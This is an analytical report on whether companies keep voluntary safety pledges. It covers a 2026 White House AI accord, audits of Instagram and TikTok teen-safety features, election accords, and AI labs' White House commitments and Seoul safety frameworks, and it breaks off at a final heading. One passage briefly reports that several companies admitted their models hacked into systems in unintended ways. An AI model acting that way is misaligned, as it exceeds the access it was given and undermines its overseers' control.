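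The accord is unlikely to have stopped the bill, because Cruz objected before the White House released the accord's text, though he may well have known that something was coming. None of the reasons Roll Call reports for his objection concerned the accord. He said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, preferred a role for "independent judges", and wanted any federal standard to deal with the growing number of state laws. He was also working on his own bill about catastrophic AI risks with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar.

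Warner's request probably had little chance in any case. Senators often seek unanimous consent for a disputed bill to make their opponents object in public. He may have chosen the day because executives were at the White House, or because the Senate was about to leave for the election campaign. The bill came up on the same date as the accord partly because of his choice, which the companies could not have controlled.

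Speaker Johnson's response was better evidence that the accord was taking the place of legislation. After the lunch he promised that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" and praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review, but he did not commit to a bill or say what he wanted in one. Malhotra and colleagues found the same effect on officials in their experiments. Johnson was already skeptical of AI regulation, so the accord may have helped him justify his position more than it changed his mind.

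Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, doubted that one meeting could settle AI regulation and saw companies' self-imposed rules as the start of a process. Hawley, also a Republican, published an op-ed that day supporting mandatory testing before release.

### Deadlines after the election

The administration took some time to organize its side of the accord. In early October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By mid-October, the task force had adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Democrats won control of Congress on November 3. On December 3, 65 days after the signing, the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates with them.

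Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has promised:

| Deadline | Promise |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
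| January 31, 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and check compliance |

The dates make it possible to identify a company that does nothing, which the September text did not. The pledges are still voluntary and require rather little. A company meets the second deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and Stan points out that there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting.

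The new Congress takes office in early January, between the two sets of deadlines. When a committee first calls them in, companies that have kept to the schedule will be able to say they have already hired auditors. That would be useful to a company worried about Democratic committee chairs. On October 2, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) described industry leaders as bracing for a Democratic Congress.

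But businesses often set deadlines for the end of the year, and a task force that adopted its charter in October could be expected to produce something by December whoever won the election. The administration also helped set the dates. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that the task force's chairs and company leaders agreed on them together. A draft schedule from before November 3 would show whether the election affected the dates.

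### Whether the accord was meant to prevent a law

The economic models of pledges give a rough way to check the forestalling reading. In the example used earlier, if the law's chance of passing falls from 50% to 20%, campaigning for it is no longer worth the cost, even if the company offers nothing. In September 2026 Warner's bill faced an objection in the Senate, a reluctant speaker in the House and a president who opposed new rules. By that reasoning, companies worried only about that bill did not need to attend the lunch.

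The companies may have been anticipating a later Congress that was more likely to pass a strict bill. The accord became firmer after the election, as the models would predict. But the deadlines are only one observation, and Trump could still veto whatever the new Congress passed.

The bargaining models fit less well because in them the government wants a law and accepts a voluntary agreement instead, whereas the government that brought these companies together did not want a law. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. With elections five weeks away and most people worried about AI, the White House had its own reason to show that it was doing something without asking Congress for a bill. Politicians may therefore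 have been at least as interested as the companies in using the accord to head off regulation.

It is unclear who proposed the terms. Basu writes that Trump "extracted" the agreement, while Johnson spoke of a statement "on behalf of the industry". The companies had already edited the framework for reviewing models, so they may have written much of the agreement too. Drafts and emails from September would show whether officials asked for anything stricter and, if so, who removed it.

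Several signatories had been asking for regulation, but their executives' general statements of support are only weak evidence that the pledges weren't meant to forestall it. A company can sincerely want a federal law and still prefer one that requires audits to one that gives a government board access to its models for 45 days. Like DuPont, a company that already has expensive safeguards may also want a law that makes its competitors pay for them. Whether each of the six supported Warner's bill, opposed it or stayed silent would be stronger evidence.

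The summer's incidents explain the accord's content better than the bill does. The accord's first layer includes a promise to stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had just admitted their models had done. The accord has no counterpart to any of the provisions that set Warner's bill apart. Senator Andy Kim cited the incidents when he spoke for the bill, so the accord and the bill may simply share a cause.

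Investors may also have been a reason for the pledges, since independent audits could reassure shareholders as well as senators. Basu notes that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock market listing warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that Altman said OpenAI would delay its listing until it could make confident decisions about safety. But Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for the largest share offerings in history would restrain themselves at the expense of profit.

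The incidents and the White House's wishes explain the September date better than any plan by the companies to stop a bill. The companies could more plausibly use the accord to forestall later legislation. If a bill like Warner's gets a hearing in 2027 and the signatories argue that their new auditors make early government access unnecessary, that will be direct evidence of their using the accord against a law. If they support mandatory access, it will be hard to argue that they signed to avoid it.

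## Did platforms do what they promised?

The first deadlines under the White House accord fall at the end of December 2026, so it is too early to know whether the six companies will meet them. Social media platforms have a longer record, which can be judged by whether they launched each promised feature, whether it works as described, and whether it is still there a year later. Facebook had not launched Clear History nine months after Mark Zuckerberg announced it. Instagram did launch its Take a Break reminders, but researchers could no longer find them in 2025.

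Companies' announcements are a poor guide to whether they kept their promises, so someone has to test the features to learn more. *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (Ma, Geissler and colleagues, 2025) examined 352 press releases and safety posts that YouTube, TikTok, Meta and Snapchat published between 2019 and 2024. It found gaps between the features companies said they had introduced and the ones people could use, unclear explanations of how features worked, and little evidence that the features reduced any risk.

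### Testing Instagram's own list

Meta's website lists 53 announcements about safety features on Instagram. In September 2025, Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* described what happened when researchers tried to use those features. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety executive, ran a first round of tests in March 2025 and a second in June and July with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research project based at New York University and Northeastern University. The tests covered 47 of the 53 announcements. Testing two of the others would have meant uploading harmful material, and the researchers decided that the remaining four were not really safety features.

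The researchers set up accounts for imaginary teenagers, left all the default settings in place, and tested the accounts immediately and again after two weeks. Other accounts belonged to imaginary parents, or to adults and teenagers who wanted to contact or harass someone. For each feature, the researchers wrote a scenario in which it ought to work, such as a strange adult trying to message a teenager, and recorded what happened on the screen. Then they gave the feature a color:

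- Red meant that the feature was gone, or that a user could get around it by accident or with less than three minutes of effort.
- Yellow meant that it worked but had a serious limitation. For example, users had to find it and switch it on, or it reduced harm without preventing it.
- Green meant that it worked, prevented harm, was on by default and made Instagram safer for other people too.

| Type of protection | Tested | Red | Yellow | Green |
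|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted contact and bullying | 24 | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| Sensitive content | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Time spent on the app | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Age checks, Teen Accounts and parental controls | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 47 | 30 (64%) | 9 (19%) | 8 (17%) |

Fairplay concludes that only the eight green features, or 17%, worked as advertised with no limitations. This is too harsh a measure of whether Meta kept its promises. Yellow features also work as described, by the researchers' own definition, so the total is 17 of 47, or 36%. A tool that teenagers must switch on protects fewer of them than a default does, but if Meta promised such a tool and delivered it, it kept its promise. The researchers also don't seem to have applied the standard for green strictly. One of the two green features for managing time appears to be Instagram's activity dashboard, which their appendix lists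 as something users activate themselves.

The percentages are also based on announcements, which don't always correspond to separate features. Three of the eight red grades for sensitive content went to announcements about blocking harmful searches, and in all three cases misspelled or reworded searches got through. Teen Accounts has its own entry on the list, as do several of the protections it includes, and another entry covers only its extension to the European Union.

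In March 2021, Instagram said it would stop adults from starting private chats with teenagers who did not follow them. Four years later, Béjar found that an adult could still start one by replying to a teenager's Story, a post that disappears after a day. Meta had fixed this by April 2025, but the researchers saw no sign that it had deleted the conversations adults had already started this way or warned the teenagers.

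The search protections failed in a way Meta could easily have found itself. Instagram had blocked a hashtag that people used to find posts about eating disorders, but when the researchers typed only part of it, autocomplete suggested alternatives that led to similar material.

The clearest case of a feature that did not last is Instagram's option to hide like and view counts on posts, introduced in May 2021 to reduce pressure on users. Meta later replaced the ability to hide view counts with one to hide share counts. It did not announce the change, so anyone relying on the original press release would think users could still hide view counts.

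Fairplay says nine of the red features could not be triggered and "appear to have been discontinued". A prompt that never appears in a test may have been withdrawn, but it may also be broken or need conditions that the test did not create. The appendix describes only a few tools as removed, including two for anonymously reporting that someone might be at risk of self-harm.

### What Meta disputed

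Meta called the findings misleading and sent a detailed reply to Barnevakten, a Norwegian children's organization, which published it in *Respons fra Meta om sikkerhetsrapport*. Most of the reply describes how the features were supposed to work rather than addressing what the researchers saw on the screen.

Instagram's Take a Break tool is gone. Meta said its reminders duplicated part of Teen Accounts, which prompt teenagers to leave the app after 60 minutes and mute notifications overnight, and that it had updated the original announcement to say so. Meta is largely right. The new reminder is on by default, which is usually an improvement, although teenagers can dismiss it for the rest of the day.

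Meta also has the better argument about safety notices, which warn teenagers to be careful in a chat with an adult. The researchers could not make the notices appear. Meta explained that it shows them only when the adult has behaved suspiciously, for instance if teenagers have blocked or reported that person. A new test account has no such history. But Meta names only some of the signals it uses, so outsiders cannot design a test that it would have to accept. Meta reported that in June 2025 teenagers blocked accounts a million times after seeing a notice, and reported another million. Those figures show that the notices exist, but not how often a suspicious adult contacts a teenager without one appearing.

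The dispute over bullying is more even. The researchers sent vicious messages from one teenager's account to another, and Instagram neither hid them nor warned the sender. Meta replied that friends may joke with each other, so its Hidden Words filter covers only message requests, which come from people the recipient does not follow. That explains why the private messages got through, but abusive comments did too, although Meta had said that Teen Accounts would filter offensive phrases out of comments. One was an insult that Meta had used as an example in 2019, when it announced that Instagram would warn people before they posted something hurtful.

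On contact with adults, the researchers and Meta mostly disagree about what teenagers need. The researchers objected that teenagers could still write to adults who did not follow them. Meta answered that it had promised to prevent unwanted contact, and that a teenager who writes first presumably wants to talk. That is a fair reading of the promise, which Meta kept. But the promise left out an obvious risk, because Instagram recommended unknown adults for the test accounts to follow, and an adult can message a teenager who follows them.

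Meta also said in its reply that 97% of teenagers aged 13 to 15 have stayed in the built-in restrictions. Teenagers that young need a parent's permission to loosen the settings, and the parent must first have set up supervision. The figure is good evidence that a locked default stays on, but it doesn't show whether the restrictions reduce harm. According to Meta, teenagers with these protections also saw less sensitive content and had less unwanted contact, but the reply gives no figures for either.

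### Who ran the test

The people behind the test were not neutral. Fairplay campaigns for the Kids Online Safety Act. Parents who blame social media for their children's deaths founded two other groups that contributed, the Molly Rose Foundation and Parents for Safe Online Spaces. Heat Initiative, which campaigns to hold technology companies responsible for child sexual exploitation, supported the project. Béjar told Hendrix (2025), in *Evaluating Instagram's Promises to Protect Teens*, that he brought the advocacy groups together because he believes only regulation will make the products safer.

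These ties probably influenced the grading standard and the language, including a claim that the protections are "substantially illusory". They are less likely to have changed what appeared in the researchers' screen recordings. Cybersecurity for Democracy did not help write the sections that call for new laws, and its policy is not to endorse legislation. The researchers published their list of features and test questions, so Meta or anyone else can repeat the tests.

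Some of the best support comes from Reuters, which had no part in the campaign. It ran its own tests and reviewed internal Meta documents. Meta had blocked a search phrase popular with accounts that promote eating disorders, but Reuters reporter Horwitz found that searching for the phrase without the space between its words still brought up such content on a teenager's account. In the documents, Meta's safety staff warned that the company had failed to maintain its systems for detecting posts about eating disorders and self-harm. They also acknowledged that Meta was slow to update a list of search terms used by potential child predators. Meta said it had since fixed the problem with the list by using an automated system that people help to run.

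Poor maintenance would explain why a feature that worked at launch fails later. Béjar told Hendrix that Meta tended to announce safety tools when press coverage was bad, after a team had worked on the problem for a couple of weeks, and that the staff then moved on. He left in 2021 and has criticized the company since, so his account alone would be weak evidence about 2025. The internal warnings are more recent, and Meta employees wrote them for their colleagues.

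### The same test on four platforms

Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern who worked on the Instagram test, led a larger one that came out in 2026. Her team tested 86 features on Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, and asked whether each one worked as the company claimed and whether a child could realistically come across it. Only 35 passed, according to Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test*. The other 51 failed in different ways:

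| Result | Features |
|---|---|
| Passed | 35 |
| Worked, but too hard to find or set up | 8 |
| Broken or very easy to get around | 34 |
| Never appeared, even when the researchers followed the company's description | 9 |

Many of the platforms' child safety features did not work as promised, with failure rates ranging from 50% on TikTok to 73% on Snapchat, Duffy reported in *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working*. On Snapchat, an adult's test account could find a child's account and send it messages, which the child could read after accepting a friend request. Snapchat said that many of the findings came from people deliberately getting around its protections, which typical users don't do. That objection is weak when the feature is meant to keep out adults who would deliberately get around it.

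In the second test, 66% of Instagram's features failed, close to the 64% that received red grades a year earlier. But the second test left out parental controls and used different criteria, so the similar figures don't show that nothing improved. Some features had improved. Adults could no longer start a chat with a teenager who did not follow them, and the researchers counted private accounts by default as a success. Instagram said its warning about hurtful comments had again failed to appear because it does not apply when the two people follow each other. If so, the warning would miss a great deal of bullying between classmates.

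Edelson's main lesson was that making the safest setting the default works very well. Removing a risky function for the youngest users also works very well, as on TikTok, where children under 13 can watch videos but not comment or send messages. Filters based on lists of forbidden words did badly on several platforms because a misspelling often defeated them.

### TikTok's 60-minute limit

TikTok's daily limit for teenagers, announced in March 2023, passes all three tests of follow-through but seems to have achieved very little. Fortune (2023) reported that after an hour, teenagers would have to enter a passcode and make what TikTok called an "active decision" to continue, while children under 13 would need a parent's passcode for another 30 minutes. The limit was still the default for all teenagers in October 2025, according to a guide for parents from National PTA (2025).

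In TikTok's experiment, its daily time limit cut teenagers' average use by a minute and a half a day, or 1.4%, which left the average 47 minutes over the limit. The result comes from confidential passages of Kentucky's complaint that the state accidentally made public in October 2024.

The state's complaint alleges that a TikTok executive approved the feature only on condition that it barely affected the company's core metrics. According to ABC News, the complaint also alleges that TikTok did not count reduced use as a success and planned to "revisit the design" if the limit cut teenagers' use by more than 10%. A 10% cut would have been about 11 minutes, seven times what the experiment found. The state says TikTok did not try to make the feature more effective afterward.

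OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) quotes a project manager who wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." On its own, that statement can be consistent with TikTok's public claim that the limit would help teenagers manage their time, since a teenager who stops to think and then keeps watching has arguably done so. The plan to redesign the feature if it reduced use too much is harder to reconcile with that claim.

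TikTok called the complaint misleading and defended its safety features, but it gave no different figure for the limit's effect. A state suing a company has a strong incentive to choose the most damaging passages, and the limit may have affected some heavy users more than the average effect suggests. Publishing the full experiment would resolve most of these doubts.

If the complaint is right, TikTok may have kept the limit partly because it brought good publicity and left use almost unchanged. The fact that a feature is still in place is therefore weak evidence of its quality. Anyone checking on a pledge should also ask what effect it had, which testing with a few accounts can't measure.

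### Promises before elections

Companies also make safety promises before elections, but their timing is weaker evidence of motive. False information about voting does the most damage just before a vote, so a company that cared only about voters would make its promises at about the same time as one that cared only about regulators.

In February 2024, 27 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, signed the AI Elections Accord at a security conference in Munich. The accord is a set of eight commitments on deceptive AI-generated content about elections. Among other things, the companies promised to develop ways of identifying AI-generated material, respond when deceptive material appeared on their platforms, and be open with the public about their policies.

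A year later, Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) compared these commitments with what the companies said they had done. The center, a law and policy institute that favors stronger regulation, used three sources:

| Who asked for a report | When | Companies that gave one |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Mark Warner, then chairman of the Intelligence Committee | May 2024 | 85% |
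| The accord's own website | September 2024 | Less than half |
| Brennan Center | December 2024 | 12 of 27 |

On average, the reports addressed about two-thirds of the eight commitments. Six signatories, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, responded all three times. Some answers were specific and others were vague. Google mentioned a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund, while X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation without saying what they did.

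The center graded generously, taking each company's best answer from the three reports and accepting it as true. But it still could not establish whether most of the promises were kept, because the accord set no measures of progress and gave outsiders no right to check. A company that stayed silent may have done a lot of work, but its silence counts against it on the promise to be open.

The companies were far more willing to answer Senator Warner than to answer a nonprofit or report on their own websites. This suggests that they take a promise more seriously when someone with power over them asks about it. But Warner asked first, when the accord was only three months old and companies may have been more eager to talk about it.

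The Mozilla Foundation's *Platforms, Promises and Politics* (Madung, 2024) covers a much longer period. Its database lists what platforms announced before and during elections in 27 countries since 2016. Meta made 96 announcements in 19 countries, and TikTok made 21 in 10. Announcements rose sharply around US elections, and African countries received the fewest.

Many of the promises changed little from one country to the next. Meta's announcements for Kenya, Nigeria and Ethiopia were nearly identical. In Brazil, researchers found that TikTok had translated parts of its American policy into Portuguese, including a promise to remove false claims about mail-in ballots. Brazil does not have voting by mail, so that promise was easy to keep there.

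In 2023, when more than 30 countries held general elections, platforms were on course to make fewer election announcements than in any year since 2017. Madung connects this to layoffs, such as those at X, which dismissed its election integrity team. The lack of a national election in the United States can't be the whole explanation, because there was none in 2019 either, when platforms made more announcements. If staff cuts were the reason, platforms also had fewer people to carry out what they had already promised.

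Madung raises the possibility that the announcements are meant to hold off stricter regulation, but the database cannot be used to test this. It records what companies said they would do, not whether they did it. It also doesn't record what legislatures were considering when each announcement came out, which is needed to separate the influence of a pending law from that of the election.

### Why the record says little about timing

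None of the companies told the public in advance what result would count as success. They have tended to emphasize how many safety tools they offer. Meta points to more than 50 on Instagram, and TikTok to "over 50 preset safety features". Outsiders can check whether a tool exists and sometimes whether it works, but only the company knows how many teenagers the tool protects. The election promises are also hard to check, because even the evidence that a company did anything comes mostly from the company.

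None of these studies compares pledges made near a political event with pledges made at other times. The Instagram list gives the month of each announcement, so it could support a rough comparison. Six entries date from January 2024, when Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate. Only one of them, parental approval for changes to a teenager's settings, clearly worked as described throughout the testing. The share of green grades on the whole list is also about one in six.

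Six entries are far too few to support a conclusion, especially since most of them come from the same two blog posts. The measures Instagram announced the day before Adam Mosseri testified in December 2021 also had mixed results. Take a Break no longer exists, but the default restriction on tagging teenagers was still working in 2025.

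## Did AI companies do what they promised?

Researchers could test Instagram's promises by opening accounts and trying the features. AI companies mostly make promises about their internal work, such as how they test models or protect them from theft. Outsiders usually have to judge these promises by what the companies publish.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The most thorough check of this kind is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. It covers the seven companies that accepted the commitments in July 2023, the eight that did so that September, and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

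All sixteen companies accepted essentially the same eight commitments, many of them vague. One was a general promise to advance privacy and protect children, among other things. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. A company earned a point if documents it had published by December 31, 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports did not count.

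Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest with their colleagues. Much of the disagreement came from the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

OpenAI had the highest score. The table shows where its points came from and how the sixteen companies did on average.

| Commitment | OpenAI's points | Average of all 16 companies |
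|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming, or attacking one's own models to find dangers | 3 of 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information about risks with governments and other companies | 4 of 4 | 53% |
| Protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model | 2 of 3 | 23% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report problems | 2 of 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 of 4 | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on what models can do, their limits and their risks | 5 of 7 | 64% |
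| Research on risks to society | 3 of 4 | 55% |
| Using AI to address society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | 35% |

OpenAI earned 25 of 30 points, or 83%. It lost one point because the researchers found no evidence of a program to detect employees who might steal model weights. It lost two more for not reporting its flagship model's limitations and appropriate uses, and another for not showing that it gave its trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. The fifth point it missed, for helping citizens understand AI, was one that no company earned. Apple came last with 4 points, or 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

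The average score was 52% in the published paper's abstract and a point or two higher elsewhere in the paper. For protecting model weights, the average was 17% in the abstract, with 11 companies at zero, but 23% in the detailed results. The difference comes from Palantir, which has all three points in the detailed results but is listed in the text among the companies with none. Either way, most companies published nothing to show they were protecting their models from theft.

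The 92% score for marking AI-generated content overstates how well the companies did. Half of them did not make models that produce audio or images, so they had nothing to mark, but they still received all four points. Those points are worth 13% of the total score, which is as much as Apple earned in total.

### When a company says nothing

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of action, though the company may have acted without disclosing it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company might guard its model weights well, for example, but keep its security measures secret to avoid helping potential thieves.

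Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that companies that make prominent public promises and say they favor transparency should be willing to show what they have done. Using only the companies' own documents also lets each company improve its score by publishing more. For each of the three indicators on protecting weights, at least one company published evidence, so it must be possible to reveal something without helping thieves.

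These are good reasons for companies to publish more, but the scores still don't measure whether companies kept their promises. The 17% score reflects how much companies tell the public about protecting their models, and is weak evidence of how well they protect them.

The scoring can also be too generous. Meta earned the child-protection point for partnering with child-safety organizations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI earned full marks for red-teaming and for rewarding outsiders who report problems. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signing, reported that OpenAI's reward program excluded problems with its models. It also cited a *Washington Post* article in which an OpenAI whistleblower said the company had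 planned the launch party for GPT-4o before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI may have improved its reward program before the end of 2024. Even so, a yes-or-no score can give a rushed test the same credit as a careful one.

The commitments made weak compliance easy. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that even a reward program that excludes many problems with models "arguably complies". The July 2023 text also covered only models more powerful than any already on the market, including GPT-4, so read literally, it required nothing of a company whose models did not exceed that level. The September version closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

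### Early and late signers

The July 2023 signers averaged 69%, and the September signers 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off, so the researchers doubt that the extra two months explain the difference. They suspect that the commitments suited the first group's businesses better.

Six of the seven July companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, and they averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, was not a member and scored 37%, much like the companies that signed in September. This suggests that signing early did not in itself lead to better follow-through, though a single company is weak evidence.

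The pledge may also have contributed little to the high scores. OpenAI published red-teaming results for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House that it would red-team its models. The researchers did not score companies' practices from before July 2023, so their results cannot show how much the commitments changed those practices.

### The Seoul deadline

The safety frameworks that sixteen companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check because they had a deadline, the Paris summit that opened on February 10, 2025. Each framework was supposed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them, according to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. As a last resort, a company that could not keep a model's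 risks below the thresholds would not develop or release it. Companies could change their approach later but had to explain why in public.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve frameworks. They appeared at roughly these times:

| Date | Company |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic |
| December 2023 | OpenAI |
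| May 2024, just before the Seoul summit | Google DeepMind |
| Summer 2024 | Magic, Naver |
| February 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (draft) |
| By March 2025 | Nvidia |

Seven of the original sixteen signers had no framework at the Seoul summit but published one later, six of them in February 2025. Five of those six frameworks appear to date from the last two weeks before the Paris summit, about 5% of the time available. The sixth was xAI's draft, and the copy that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) links to is dated ten days after the summit opened.

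This bunching is much clearer than any pattern in announcements before hearings, and it has an obvious cause. When Meta released its framework in the week before the summit, Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) pointed out that the company had already committed to doing so. The center commended Meta for keeping its promise but found omissions and ambiguities in the framework.

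On February 19, The Midas Project (2025), a technology watchdog group, announced its grades for the sixteen original signers. Anthropic's B- was the highest, and six companies received F. The group counted six companies that had fully met the commitments, four that had partly met them, and six that had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies.

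These numbers are consistent with METR's index, which has frameworks from ten of the sixteen companies. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other four had published nothing: Inflection, the French company Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu, a Chinese company now called Z.ai. Meta and xAI had published something, but The Midas Project judged that neither had done everything it promised.

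MLex (2025) reported that four more companies signed three days before the Paris summit. The index includes Magic and Nvidia but not the other two, the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI.

In December 2025, METR still listed the same twelve frameworks, so by its count none of the six companies without one in March had published one since. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), however, lists a framework from one of the six, Zhipu, as published and partly in effect. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, relied partly on companies' survey answers, while METR indexes the documents themselves. Even if the institute is right about Zhipu, the other five companies had not published a framework ten months after the deadline.

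### What the frameworks promised

Some of the published frameworks lacked contents that the companies had promised in Seoul. In March 2025, METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, eight included conditions for stopping a release, and seven included conditions for stopping development. The Seoul text had called for all three. Amazon, for example, published its framework on time but did not say when it would stop developing a model.

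Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), then all at the nonprofit SaferAI, examined the quality of the twelve frameworks in more detail in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each framework on 65 criteria taken mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

Companies could reasonably object that AI developers have had much less time than airlines to learn how to manage risk. But the researchers calculated that a company adopting the best provision any of the twelve had written on each point would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall is therefore on points where a competitor has already written a better provision.

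The three frameworks that existed before Seoul, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, scored an average of 29%, while the six written for the deadline in February 2025 averaged about 18%. The three companies had been working on these risks for longer and had revised their frameworks by the time the researchers graded them, which explains the gap better than a rush to meet the deadline does. Magic and Naver published their frameworks months before the deadline and scored only 11% and 10%.

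SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can judge whether G42's was too generous.

Weak wording is a larger problem than missing sections. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major steps like pausing development. Nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to consider something. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

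### Promises that changed

OpenAI's first framework rated each model's risk in several areas as low, medium, high or critical. The company could continue developing a model only if the risk that remained after safeguards was "high" or lower. The second version, from April 2025, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development once a model reaches a critical level of capability. OpenAI makes the judgment under both versions, but it now only has to decide that its safeguards are sufficient, rather than assign a risk rating that others could question.

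OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks it tracked under the framework. It said it would address persuasion through other measures, such as restricting the use of its products in political campaigns and investigating misuse. This approach is reasonable, but it means that no threshold in the framework would stop the release of a highly manipulative model. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its own framework, as METR shows in its December 2025 comparison.

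OpenAI's new framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would do this only after confirming that the risks had changed, and that it would announce the decision.

Anthropic made a similar argument about competitors when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The first version, from September 2023, had committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic argued that pausing alone while less careful developers continued might make the world less safe. The new version also promised regular public reports on the risks of its models, which would give outsiders more to examine.

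The argument has some merit, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the original promise in 2023. The Seoul text, which the company signed the following year, makes no exception for competition. It does allow companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why, and Anthropic gave a public explanation. Even so, anyone who relied on the original promise when deciding whether a law was necessary would have been counting on a pause that the company no longer promised.

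Such changes are getting harder to follow. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy from September 2023 to May 2025, and five from February 2026 onward. Anyone judging whether the company kept a promise first has to find the version that applied at the time. Stelling and colleagues add that some companies have weakened commitments without clear justification, which makes it difficult to tell whether they have learned something new or are lowering their standards.

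By July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Several of the seven reviewers are well-known critics of how companies develop advanced AI, so their low grades are partly a matter of opinion. The changes to the commitments are easier to verify, since anyone can compare the old and new texts.

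The California law that took effect in January 2026 may discourage strong promises. Stelling and colleagues note that a large developer can now be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A company that promises less in that document can be fined for less. Anthropic rewrote its policy less than two months after the law took effect, but the law is not an obvious cause. The company had published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, so it could change the older policy without changing the document it wrote for regulators.

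### Missing and late test reports

xAI committed in its framework to sharing the results of its evaluations, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report how they tested a model and what they found.

xAI's framework was still the February draft, in which the company had said it would publish a revised version within three months. The revision took six months and left out the draft's specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4 had by then exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack capabilities. This sequence looks bad for xAI, but it does not prove that the company removed the thresholds because its model had passed them. xAI could also point out that it had called the document a draft and described measures it "could" use.

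That November, the Future of Life Institute recorded xAI's framework as substantially implemented, based on the company's answer to the institute's survey. A company that had removed its thresholds could truthfully give that answer, because it would have less to implement.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 but did not publish the model card until about three weeks later. Before publishing it, Google said the card was not yet out because the release was experimental. In August, 60 British politicians accused the company in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments by publishing the card late. Google said it had kept its commitments.

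The text of the Seoul commitments doesn't settle whether Google broke its promise. Signers promised to assess risks before deploying a model and to be open about how they carried out the commitments, but AGORA's copy includes no deadline for publishing test results and doesn't specify whether an experimental release counts as deployment. Google could therefore have tested the model on time and technically kept its promise while people used the model for weeks without seeing the results. A requirement to publish the model card on the day the public gets access would have prevented the dispute.

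### Whether deadlines help

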